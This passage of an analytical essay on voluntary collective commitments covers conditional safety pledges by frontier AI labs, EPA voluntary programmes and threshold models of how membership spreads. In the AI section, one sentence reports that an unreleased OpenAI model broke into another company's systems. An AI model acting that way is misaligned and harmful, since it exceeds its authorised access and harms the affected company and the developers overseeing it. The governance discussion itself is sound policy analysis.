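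| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
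| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

When Anthropic is well ahead, it loses relatively little by being cautious, because no rival is close enough to overtake it at once. Askell and her co-authors call this low exposure. The promise applies under that condition and lapses when a rival is close enough to overtake Anthropic.

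The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is the true conditional commitment. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of such measures at every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to block it. Unlike a promise that takes effect once enough firms sign, it can't bring a group of firms to start together, because it depends on what rivals can already show.

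None of the three requires a delay in a close race between several careful companies and a careless one, which is probably the case that worries people most. In that case, Anthropic has promised mainly to be open about what it is doing. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing, so rivals cannot rely on it.

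### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve

OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, but its commitment applies by default. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

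Google DeepMind set a vaguer condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company called the safety of advanced AI a global public good and recommended some of its safeguards to the whole industry. It argued that these would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI's clause looks most like Anthropic's old one, which began with a high standard and allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now begins with a lower standard and will raise it if others do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's approach is stronger on paper, since the company has to justify each exception in public. But the clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026,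 after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems.

Each of the three companies judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, so a fourth developer that ignores safety could give all of them a reason to do less. Each could also justify its own conduct by pointing to the other two, whether all three were careful or careless.

### The case for the change and the objections

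The best argument for version 3.0 is that Anthropic was unlikely to keep the old promise. Williams and Freund had already doubted that it would pause. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, and it agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

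Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company won't keep, but they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have got governments' attention in a way that a worrying report won't. They note that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

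Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the company best known for safety treats its earlier promises as unrealistic, others can weaken theirs without adopting its reports. This worry is especially relevant to conditional commitments, because each firm that weakened its promises would make it harder for the rest to meet conditions that depend on what others do.

The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it still broke them after people had relied on them, and that this made future coordination harder between labs and with governments. In terms of Askell's comparison, a broken promise lowers q, the probability rivals assign to Anthropic being careful next time. The objection seems right even if the new policy is better than the old one.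 Anthropic could have limited the damage by drawing more attention to the escape clause while people were praising the promise.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic was forced to abandon its commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments next to the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. A company that helps set the pace of the race can't treat it as entirely outside its control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying a model.

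### Who moves first

By mid-2026 the companies were describing their problem much as the theorists had. In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic conceded a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of four leading labs then asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed.

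In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorted possible measures by how many others must take part. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries and, in some cases, government support, because such agreements are legally difficult. A worldwide slowdown would also require authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and a conditional commitment needs that verification.

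OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly responded to that offer by saying that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains such cases as a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practices. This gives rivals a reason to match an unconditional promise, though it probably works best for practices that cost little.

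Both companies also slowed down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. It did so without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its shares rose 8 per cent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. These pauses count against the strongest form of the collective action argument, that no company can stop unless all do. However, they lasted only days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up its lead for a year.

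People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that, for anything longer, OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

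## Benefits that only members receive

A conditional promise works only if each firm can see what its rivals are doing. A sponsor can avoid this problem by offering a benefit that a firm gets only if it joins, whether or not its rivals do. Olson thought large groups needed such benefits. Some political scientists and economists now treat them as the main reason firms join voluntary programmes.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

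Economists call a toll road with little traffic a club good because its owner can turn away drivers who don't pay, and one more car doesn't get in the others' way. Potoski and Prakash argue that a voluntary environmental programme also supplies a club good, which is a reputation. Only members can use the programme's name, and one member's use doesn't prevent another's.

Members earn this reputation mainly by cutting pollution. Cleaner air, the purpose of the programme, is a by-product for a firm that only wants the reputation.

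Under the joining inequality, a firm joins whenever the members-only benefit, s, is larger than the cost, c, even if its signature has no effect on the pledge's chance of success. In the earlier industry of 500 firms, each stayed out because joining cost $4 million and its signature was worth only $90,000. If customers would pay a member an extra $5 million a year for its products, every firm would join, because none could get that money without joining.

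The free-rider problem disappears only if people outside the programme reward firms for joining. Potoski and Prakash warn that customers, investors and regulators may not provide the rewards that members expect. To do so, they have to know about the programme and believe that its members behave better than other firms.

Of the three groups, customers are the least certain to reward members. A shopper who pays an extra dollar for paint from a cleaner factory makes no noticeable difference to the air, so shoppers can free-ride just as firms can. The club account partly moves the free-rider problem from firms to their customers, and it works only if enough shoppers get some private satisfaction from buying the cleaner paint. Investors have a more selfish reason to favour members if cleaner firms face fewer fines and lawsuits. Regulators can save money by inspecting members less, provided membership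 shows which firms they can trust.

### Strict standards and long membership lists

A stricter standard gives a programme a better reputation but costs its members more. More members make a programme better known, but once every firm has joined, membership no longer distinguishes the best. Some sponsors address this by offering grades. LEED, an American label for green buildings, has grades from "certified" to "platinum".

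Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a working paper also called *Green Clubs*, modeled this choice. Identical firms can each make their product cleaner at extra cost. Buyers can't see how clean a firm is, so they pay extra only if a club vouches for it. Members share the cost of running the club. As the club grows, each member's share falls at first because more firms split the fixed costs, and later rises because a large club is harder to manage.

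Suppose the standard requires each member to remove x units of pollution. This costs the member 10x (all amounts are in thousands of dollars), and buyers pay an extra 20x − x² for its product. Running a club of n firms costs each member 50/n + n/2. If the club is open to everyone, firms join until the next one would lose money by joining.

| Units each member must remove | Extra revenue minus clean-up cost | Members | Total units removed |
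|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 39 | 117 |
| 5 | 25 | 47 | 235 |
| 6.5 | 22.75 | 43 | 280 |
| 8 | 16 | 28 | 224 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Tightening a lax standard attracts members because buyers pay more for a cleaner product. Above 5 units, tightening the standard further reduces membership, but the total clean-up keeps growing until the standard reaches about 6.5 units.

Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that an industry association wants the highest profit for its average member, while an environmental group wants the largest total clean-up. In this example, the association would set the standard at 5 and admit only ten firms, because running costs per member are lowest with ten. Each member would gain $15,000, but together they would remove only 50 units. The environmental group would choose a standard of about 6.5 and admit 43 firms, which would gain almost nothing.

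A government cares about both profits and clean air, but the law usually requires it to treat firms equally, so it can't turn any away. Firms will keep joining until they no longer gain from membership, so the government can do little to raise profits and would also choose about 6.5. Van 't Veld and Kotchen find that such a government may prefer to leave the club to industry if the public benefit is small, and to environmentalists if it is large. In the example, the industry's small club is better for society if each unit removed is worth less than about $640 to the public.

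In the model, members can also cheat. Buyers stop paying extra if they realise that a club has grown too big for its standard to be believable, so a government that can't limit membership directly might choose imperfect monitoring on purpose to keep the club small. If buyers don't notice that the club is too big, imperfect monitoring won't keep it small, and the government has even more reason to leave the club to someone else.

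### What a government can offer

A government can reward members with lighter regulation, which a trade association can't do. The European Union, for example, gave some legal advantages to AI developers that signed its code of practice. But when Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, compared three of the EPA's programmes, they found that those with larger rewards attracted fewer firms.

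| | 33/50 | Performance Track | Project XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to join | Send a short letter | Fill in a 29-page application and show a good legal record | Negotiate with officials and local groups, for 26 months on average |
| Main benefits | A certificate | Fewer routine inspections, less reporting, meetings with senior officials | Exemptions from specific rules |
| Members | About 1,300 companies | 533 facilities | About 50 projects |

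The more the EPA gives members of a voluntary program, the more proof it demands from applicants. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the agency's fear of embarrassment. If the EPA exempts a factory from a rule and the factory then poisons a river, Congress and the newspapers will blame the EPA. Companies spent an average of about $350,000 on a proposal for the agency's Project XL.

A few of the rewards were large. Intel no longer needed about 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at one semiconductor factory, which probably saved it millions of dollars. But most rewards were small. The EPA estimated that lighter reporting and similar relief under Performance Track would save its members a total of about $700,000 over three years. When the agency proposed larger benefits, environmental groups objected. A government therefore can't simply raise s until firms join, because c tends to rise with it.

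The membership figures make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the EPA invited thousands of polluting companies to join 33/50, while Performance Track accepted only facilities with good records. But Coglianese and Nash also looked at all 29 EPA programmes of this kind running in 2004, and believe that the pattern holds across them.

Access to officials is harder to assess. Performance Track members could meet senior EPA staff and discuss what regulatory relief the agency should offer next, which gave them some say in later rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether firms joined for this reason. Firms can also sometimes have a say without being members. While the EPA was designing 33/50, companies that had already cut their pollution argued against measuring progress from 1990 or 1991, which would have favoured firms that had waited to make cuts, and the EPA chose 1988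 as the baseline.

### Who joined 33/50

The best evidence on members-only benefits comes from the 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Factories had to report their releases to a public register whether or not they joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model doesn't apply to the programme, because each firm chose its own target rather than meeting a common standard.

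The table is based on the final report of EPA (1999).

| When the EPA first invited them | Companies | Joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 (the largest polluters) | 509 | 328 | 64% |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| 1992–94 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% |
| Never | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% |
| All eligible companies | 10,167 | 1,294 | 13% |

The EPA invited 7,555 companies, and about 17 per cent joined. These members had produced more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases. This roughly fits Olson's theory, which predicts that the largest firms will contribute and the rest will stay out. But the EPA also tried harder to recruit the largest polluters, which may partly explain why they joined at a high rate.

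Surprisingly many companies refused to join, even though joining took only a letter. Most must have thought the certificate was worth very little, or worried about making a public promise they might not keep.

### Customers, reputation and technical help

The first studies suggested that firms joined to please customers. *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation* (Arora and Cason, 1995) found that the firms most likely to join were large firms with substantial releases, in industries where many firms competed. *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (Arora and Cason, 1996) found that more firms joined in industries with more consumer contact.

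Arora and Cason summarised their early results for general readers in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources* in 1994. Of the more than 7,000 firms in their sample, 1,100 had joined. They used an industry's advertising spending to measure its contact with consumers, and found that industries that advertised more were more likely to take part. This evidence is indirect, since a firm in a heavily advertised industry may sell only to other manufacturers.

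Studies that looked at what each firm sold mostly failed to confirm the result. Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, studied 218 manufacturers from the S&P 500. Makers of consumer goods were more likely than other manufacturers to join WasteWise, a programme on office and packaging waste, but no more likely to join 33/50. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also found that firms selling directly to consumers were no more likely to join 33/50. They doubt that the public knew who the members were, because even researchers had trouble getting the names.

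Videras and Alberini still think that publicity mattered, because firms that published an environmental report were more likely to be members of all three programmes they studied. Such reports are aimed at investors as well as the public, so reputation may have mattered to firms even if shoppers took no notice. But their data on 33/50 start in 1993, after most members had joined, so some firms may have started publishing reports because they were members and had progress to describe.

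Members also got technical help. The EPA ran workshops and gave them access to a database on preventing pollution. If this attracted firms, those that did little research of their own should have been the most likely to join. Videras and Alberini found this pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for firms' environmental records and practices. Innes and Sam found weak evidence of the opposite, that firms that spent more on research were slightly more likely to join. Technical help may have mattered to some firms, but the evidence that it did is poor.

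### Relief from inspectors

A firm in trouble with regulators could hope to earn gentler treatment by joining. Videras and Alberini found that firms were more likely to belong to 33/50 if regulators had ordered them to clean up hazardous waste, or had held them potentially responsible for more contaminated sites. This result held when they added all their other variables, unlike the effect of research spending. The link was much weaker for Green Lights, the lighting programme, where a firm's waste record was hardly relevant.

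Innes and Sam tested the idea more fully by studying firms before and after they joined. They compared 165 manufacturers that joined in 1991 with 160 that did not. In 1989 and 1990, regulators took enforcement action under the Clean Air Act against 42 per cent of the future members and 10 per cent of the others. Much of this gap reflects size, since the members had about seven times as many employees on average. After allowing for size, releases, industry and other differences, they estimated that a past enforcement action made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join. More past inspections also made joining more likely.

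They then followed the firms' factories until 1995. The table shows the share of factories that regulators inspected, or took action against, at least once in an average year.

| | Members, 1989–91 | Members, 1992–95 | Non-members, 1989–91 | Non-members, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Enforcement actions increased for everyone, but less for members. Holding other differences constant, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced a factory's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26 per cent and its chance of facing an enforcement action by 44 per cent. The EPA didn't charge for membership, so this was a valuable benefit for firms that regulators already watched closely.

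The EPA had said that 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief and non-members no extra attention. Arora and Cason believed this in 1994. They noted that eight of the 23 companies the EPA fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993 were members, and that those eight got the largest fines. They added that states did most of the enforcement, so a federal agency probably couldn't protect its members. But 23 companies is a small sample, and Innes and Sam's study covered both state and federal inspections over seven years.

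It's harder to explain why firms would have joined in 1991 for a reward that the EPA denied would exist. Perhaps they knew from experience that inspectors go easier on companies that cooperate. Or a fine in 1990 may have led a firm to hire better managers, who then joined the programme and also left inspectors fewer violations to find. Innes and Sam controlled for each factory's past violations and releases, and found no sign in statistical tests that hidden differences between firms explained the result. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. There is fairly good evidence that members got gentler treatment, but weaker evidence that they joined to get it.

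Innes and Sam also tested whether firms joined to avoid boycotts. They counted a firm as exposed if campaigners were boycotting some product made by its industry, though none of the firms they studied was itself a target. Exposed firms were more likely to join, but the effect was significant in only one of the two models that included boycott exposure, and only at the 10 per cent level. This is weak evidence that firms joined out of fear of consumers.

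Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join. Innes and Sam take this as a sign that firms wanted to prevent stricter laws. If so, the benefit was not limited to members, because non-members would avoid those laws too.

### Members that pollute more

A firm that joins for gentler treatment may have no interest in cutting pollution. The EPA didn't check whether companies kept their promises, but it could compare the promises with the public register afterwards. Of the 779 members whose promises it could measure, 593 kept them. The other 186 had promised to cut their releases by about half, but by 1995 had cut them by 14 per cent.

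Researchers disagree about whether membership reduced pollution. By the EPA's figures, members cut their releases by 64 per cent between 1988 and 1995, and non-members by 40 per cent. But over a quarter of the fall in national releases came before the programme began. Innes and Sam estimated that joining cut members' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. According to Coglianese and Nash, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out two chemicals that an international treaty was already phasing out, and found no reduction in most industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who compared individual facilities, found no reduction either.

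*Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. In the paper's model, joining has two opposite effects on a factory. Regulators and the public become less suspicious of it, so it can pollute a little more without getting into trouble. But because its owner has made a public promise, campaigners may accuse it of greenwashing if its pollution is high, and this danger grows quickly with the amount it releases. Below some threshold of pollution, the first effect is stronger, and members pollute more than they would have outside the programme. Above the threshold, the fear of exposure is stronger, and they pollute less.

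Zhang and Khanna tested this on factory data from 33/50. Among factories that joined in 1991, those below the threshold released an estimated 113 per cent more than they would have as non-members, while those above it released 55 per cent less. Across all these members, joining reduced releases by about 25 per cent. If this is right, a study could easily find a large effect or none, depending on which factories it included.

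Zhang and Khanna call the small polluters free-riders, but these firms had joined, so their behaviour is closer to shirking. The finding is less certain than the figure of 113 per cent suggests. When they added factories that joined after 1991, members below the threshold no longer polluted more, though members above it still made much larger cuts. Zhang and Khanna suspect that the threshold differed from year to year, which would make the effect harder to detect. The model fits the fact that so many firms refused a free certificate, because a public promise is a burden if outsiders can check it.

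### Do firms really differ from protesters?

Private rewards hardly helped to predict who protested in Finkel and Muller's German panel, but a firm's history with regulators predicted fairly well whether it joined the 33/50 program. The simplest explanation is that firms have more to gain, since joining may help them avoid inspections, legal fees and fines, whereas protesters get the approval of friends.

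But the two groups of researchers also measured different things. Finkel and Muller asked people whether they thought protest worked and whether their own part mattered. The studies of 33/50 relied mostly on public records of inspections, fines, releases and sales. None of them asked managers in 1991 whether they expected the programme to succeed or thought it needed their company, so these studies can't show whether such beliefs influenced the decision to join.

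The most consistent finding, that large polluters joined, fits both kinds of motive. A large polluter has more to fear from inspectors and the press, but it also makes more difference to the outcome. The average company in the EPA's first round of invitations had released about 24 times as much as the average company in the second, so its managers could reasonably have thought that the national target depended on firms like theirs. Records of size and releases can't show which motive led these firms to join.

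Videras and Alberini came closest to measuring what managers cared about. Firms that tied senior managers' pay to environmental performance were more likely to belong to 33/50, even after controlling for size and record. These firms' leaders may have cared about pollution, or they may have had only a financial reason to reduce it.

Surveys probably understate private motives, because people may not like to admit that they marched to impress their friends, and executives may not like to say that they signed to keep inspectors away. Public records have the opposite weakness, since they contain almost no evidence of whether someone joined out of conviction.

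Firms probably respond more to private rewards than protesters do, because the link between past enforcement and joining remained after researchers controlled for firm size and releases. This doesn't show that such rewards matter more to firms than the belief that a pledge will work. Testing that would require asking managers about their beliefs before they decide whether to join, then comparing their answers with the firm's record with regulators. A sponsor could learn even more by offering lighter inspection to randomly chosen firms and measuring how much more often they joined than other firms.

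## How membership grows and how it unravels

Firms rarely decide on a pledge at the same time. A firm that hasn't signed can see who has, and if the number of signatories matters to it, the order in which firms decide may determine how many end up joining. The models of stable coalitions leave out this order because they cover only which groups would hold together once every firm has decided.

### Joining thresholds

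An actor's joining threshold is the number or share of others that must have joined before it will. In the earlier pledge whose members lost $5 million of business to every rival outside it, each of the five firms had a threshold of three.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used a riot as his main example. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A person's threshold is the crowd size at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, and it differs from person to person.

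In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will riot after seeing one other person do it, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person instead needed to see two rioters, the first would still break a window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expects newspapers to describe a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

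A small change in one firm's threshold, the number of members it waits for before joining, can stop a pledge from spreading. In an industry of 20 firms with thresholds from 0 to 19, every firm eventually joins. But if the firm with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two members, only one firm joins. The sponsor would probably conclude that the industry didn't want the pledge, though the other 19 firms feel as they did before. The sponsor could rescue the pledge by persuading any one more firm to sign early, since the rest will follow once there are two members.

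Thresholds in a real industry are unlikely to be so evenly spread. In the next example, most of the 20 firms have middling ones.

| Number of firms | Others that must have joined first | Members once these firms join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 to 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 to 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 to 18 | 20 |

If firms look at the membership list once a year, membership grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 18 and 20. Plotted against time, these numbers form an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

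If the two firms that wait for two members waited for three instead, membership would stop growing at two. Those two firms could restart growth with a conditional commitment to sign together. Each would then have three fellow members, and the four firms in the next row would join as well.

Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were bunched around the average, about six people rioted. When he spread them out slightly more, past a standard deviation of about 12.2, but kept the same average, the number jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread puts more people at the low end, and a riot can't start without them. The economist Thomas Schelling built a similar model at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same group may settle at more than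 one level of participation.

Chance matters too. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city whose residents' thresholds are evenly spread, about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none. An industry has far fewer members, so a single unusual chief executive could determine whether a commitment spreads.

People also watch their friends more closely than strangers. Suppose someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has sees 48 of 100 people rioting, including 15 of their 20 friends. If friends count double, the weighted share is 52.5 per cent, so the person joins in. Friendships don't always help a riot spread, though. When Granovetter's team added them to the evenly spread crowd, the most common result was a single rioter. Firms probably also give extra weight to their closest competitors, so which firms sign may matter as much as how many do.

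The model leaves out two things that matter for firms. A firm can look ahead and may sign second if it's confident that a third will follow. Some firms also become less willing to join as membership grows, because they would rather free-ride.

### Critical mass

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (1985), by the sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira, helps explain where they come from by looking at how much of the public good each extra contribution produces. When contributions are complements, each adds more than the last and the hard part is getting started, whereas substitutes add less and less, so the hard part is keeping people from free-riding once others have begun. A critical mass is a small group of people with enough interest or resources to make the first contributions.

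Suppose an industry has 20 firms, success is worth $50 million to each, and joining costs $2 million. With n members, the chance of success is 0.9 × (n/20)² for an accelerating pledge and 0.9 × [1 − (1 − n/20)²] for a decelerating one. Both reach 90 per cent when every firm joins. The table shows what the next signature is worth to the firm that signs, in millions of dollars.

| Members so far | Accelerating pledge | Decelerating pledge |
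|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

Nobody joins the accelerating pledge at first, because an early signature is worth far less than the $2 million it costs. But once nine firms have joined, the tenth gains by joining, and so does every firm after it. Membership would stay near zero, perhaps for years, and then rise quickly to 20. The decelerating pledge attracts firms at once but levels off at 11 members, with nine free-riders and a 72 per cent chance of success. Many pledges probably accelerate at first, while each new name makes them more credible, and decelerate later, when the last few names add little. Their membership would follow an S-curve that flattens before everyone has joined.

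An accelerating pledge could get its first nine members if some firms cared much more than others about its success. The first firm would have to value success at about $890 million, the second at about $300 million, the fifth at about $100 million and the ninth at about $52 million, so the first few would have to be very unusual. Alternatively, nine ordinary firms could sign together under a quorum, and each would be about $7 million better off than with no pledge, even if nobody else joined.

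Oliver and her co-authors also noticed that order matters when each contribution adds less than the one before. If the keenest contributors go first, the others see little left to gain and stay out. If the less keen go first, while a contribution still achieves a lot, the keenest will often contribute anyway. A sponsor would therefore do well to recruit less keen firms first, though those firms may realize that the keenest would act without them.

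Acharya, Engle and Wang (2025), in *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize*, give large firms a similar starting role in climate pledges. In their model, commitments by large firms and institutional investors can coordinate other firms' moves to green technology. They also find that net-zero commitments are linked to a firm's size and to ownership by green investors who hold shares in many firms.

### An S-curve doesn't prove imitation

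Firms that ignore each other can produce the same curve as firms that copy each other. Suppose 20 firms each join once the cost of complying falls below what membership is worth to them, and the cost falls every year as equipment gets cheaper. The firms value membership differently, so one joins in the first year, one in the second, two in the third, four in the fourth, six in the fifth, four in the sixth and two in the seventh. Membership again goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 18 and 20.

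A sponsor's recruiting can also affect how membership grows. Firms joined the EPA's 33/50 programme largely in waves because the agency sent its invitations in waves.

To tell whether firms join by imitating others, researchers need to know which other firms each firm was watching, and whether firms with more contact with members joined sooner. Even then, they could not be sure, because firms in close contact often share customers, investors and regulators, and may join at the same time for the same outside reason.

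### Banks and the Equator Principles

The Equator Principles, launched in June 2003, cover project finance, or large loans for projects such as dams and pipelines. A bank that adopts them promises not to lend to projects that fail certain social and environmental standards. According to *The Equator Principles*, a paper for a United Nations inquiry, membership grew from ten founding banks to 83 by December 2015.

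Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, studied 761 banks that arranged such loans between 2003 and 2014. Sixty of them adopted the principles.

| Period | New adopters | Average per year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004–06 | 14 | 4.7 | 28 |
| 2007–09 | 19 | 6.3 | 47 |
| 2010–12 | 8 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 2013–14 | 5 | 2.5 | 60 |

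The founders signed together, others joined at a slow, steady rate, and adoption slowed further after 2009. By the end, only 8 per cent of the banks had adopted the principles. This pattern is not an S-curve and looks more like the decelerating pledge, but counting banks may be misleading because the early adopters were so large. The ten founders had about 30 per cent of the market, and a year later 25 members had about 75 per cent. Measured by lending, most of the growth happened within about a year.

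Banks usually share project loans, so Contreras and colleagues could see which banks worked together. They estimated how a non-adopter's chance of adopting in a given year depended on its partners. Simply arranging loans with an adopter made little difference. How heavily the adopter relied on the bank mattered more. An adopter that does much of its lending with one partner has a strong reason to want that partner to share the work of checking projects. After 12 years, an estimated 55 per cent of banks under strong pressure of this kind had adopted, compared with 40 per cent of those under weak pressure.

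These rates are useful mainly for comparison. They add up yearly chances, which overstates the share of banks that adopt, and the study counts pairs of banks, so busy lenders appear many times.

Banks that relied heavily on adopters adopted at a rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for banks that relied on them little. Contreras and colleagues suggest that the heavily reliant banks had learned to meet the standards in shared deals, so they remained attractive partners without promising anything about their other loans. If so, they were getting a benefit intended only for members without joining.

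Outside pressure also worked. An average-sized bank was about 67 per cent more likely to adopt in a given year if the campaign group BankTrack had listed one of the bank's loans as harmful the year before. The effect was weaker for banks with a large market share.

The study is fairly good evidence that close partners influence each other, but banks that often lend together may also be responding to similar clients and critics. Contreras and colleagues controlled for each bank's region and market share, which accounts for only some of these similarities. They also found that pressure from the 14 earliest adopters was no more effective than pressure from later ones, which counts against the idea that a pledge's founders are a critical mass.

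### Climate targets and industry peers

*Firm Commitments*, a 2021 draft by Bolton and Kacperczyk, looks for peer effects among a much larger set of companies, about 17,000 listed firms from 2011 to 2019. It covers two kinds of climate commitment: reporting emissions targets to CDP, a body that collects companies' environmental data, and joining the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks targets against climate science. The initiative grew from a handful of firms in 2014 to just over 50 by the end of 2015, and more than 300 joined in each of 2019 and 2020.

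Bolton and Kacperczyk found that a firm was more likely to commit if a larger share of firms in its industry had committed by the previous year. In the CDP data, a rise in that share from 10 to 20 per cent went with an increase of about 6 percentage points in a firm's chance of committing. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent went with an increase of about 7 points, so the effect seemed to grow as more firms joined, which is what a critical mass model predicts.

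These estimates allow for lasting differences between industries but not between firms. When Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each firm with itself in other years, the effect shrank to about 2 points in both cases, and the sign of acceleration disappeared. Part of the original pattern probably arose because some industries have many firms that were always likely to commit.

Even the smaller effect may not be imitation. A new regulation or an investor campaign can push firms across an industry to join in the same year, and comparing each firm with itself over time doesn't rule this out. The green investors whom Acharya and colleagues studied could create this kind of pressure, since they own shares in competing firms and can press all of them at once.

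Bolton and Kacperczyk also found that, within an industry, firms with lower emissions were more likely to commit. If the firms with the lowest costs of joining do so first, those that remain face higher costs. Membership growth can then slow even if each new member puts more pressure on the rest.

### Cereal makers and advertising to children

In April 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission recommended that the food industry consider what to do about childhood obesity. That November the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business association, launched a pledge to advertise healthier food to children. Four companies sold more than 80 per cent of children's cereal. Three of them, Kellogg's, General Mills and PepsiCo (which owns Quaker), joined in 2006, and the fourth, Post, joined in 2009.

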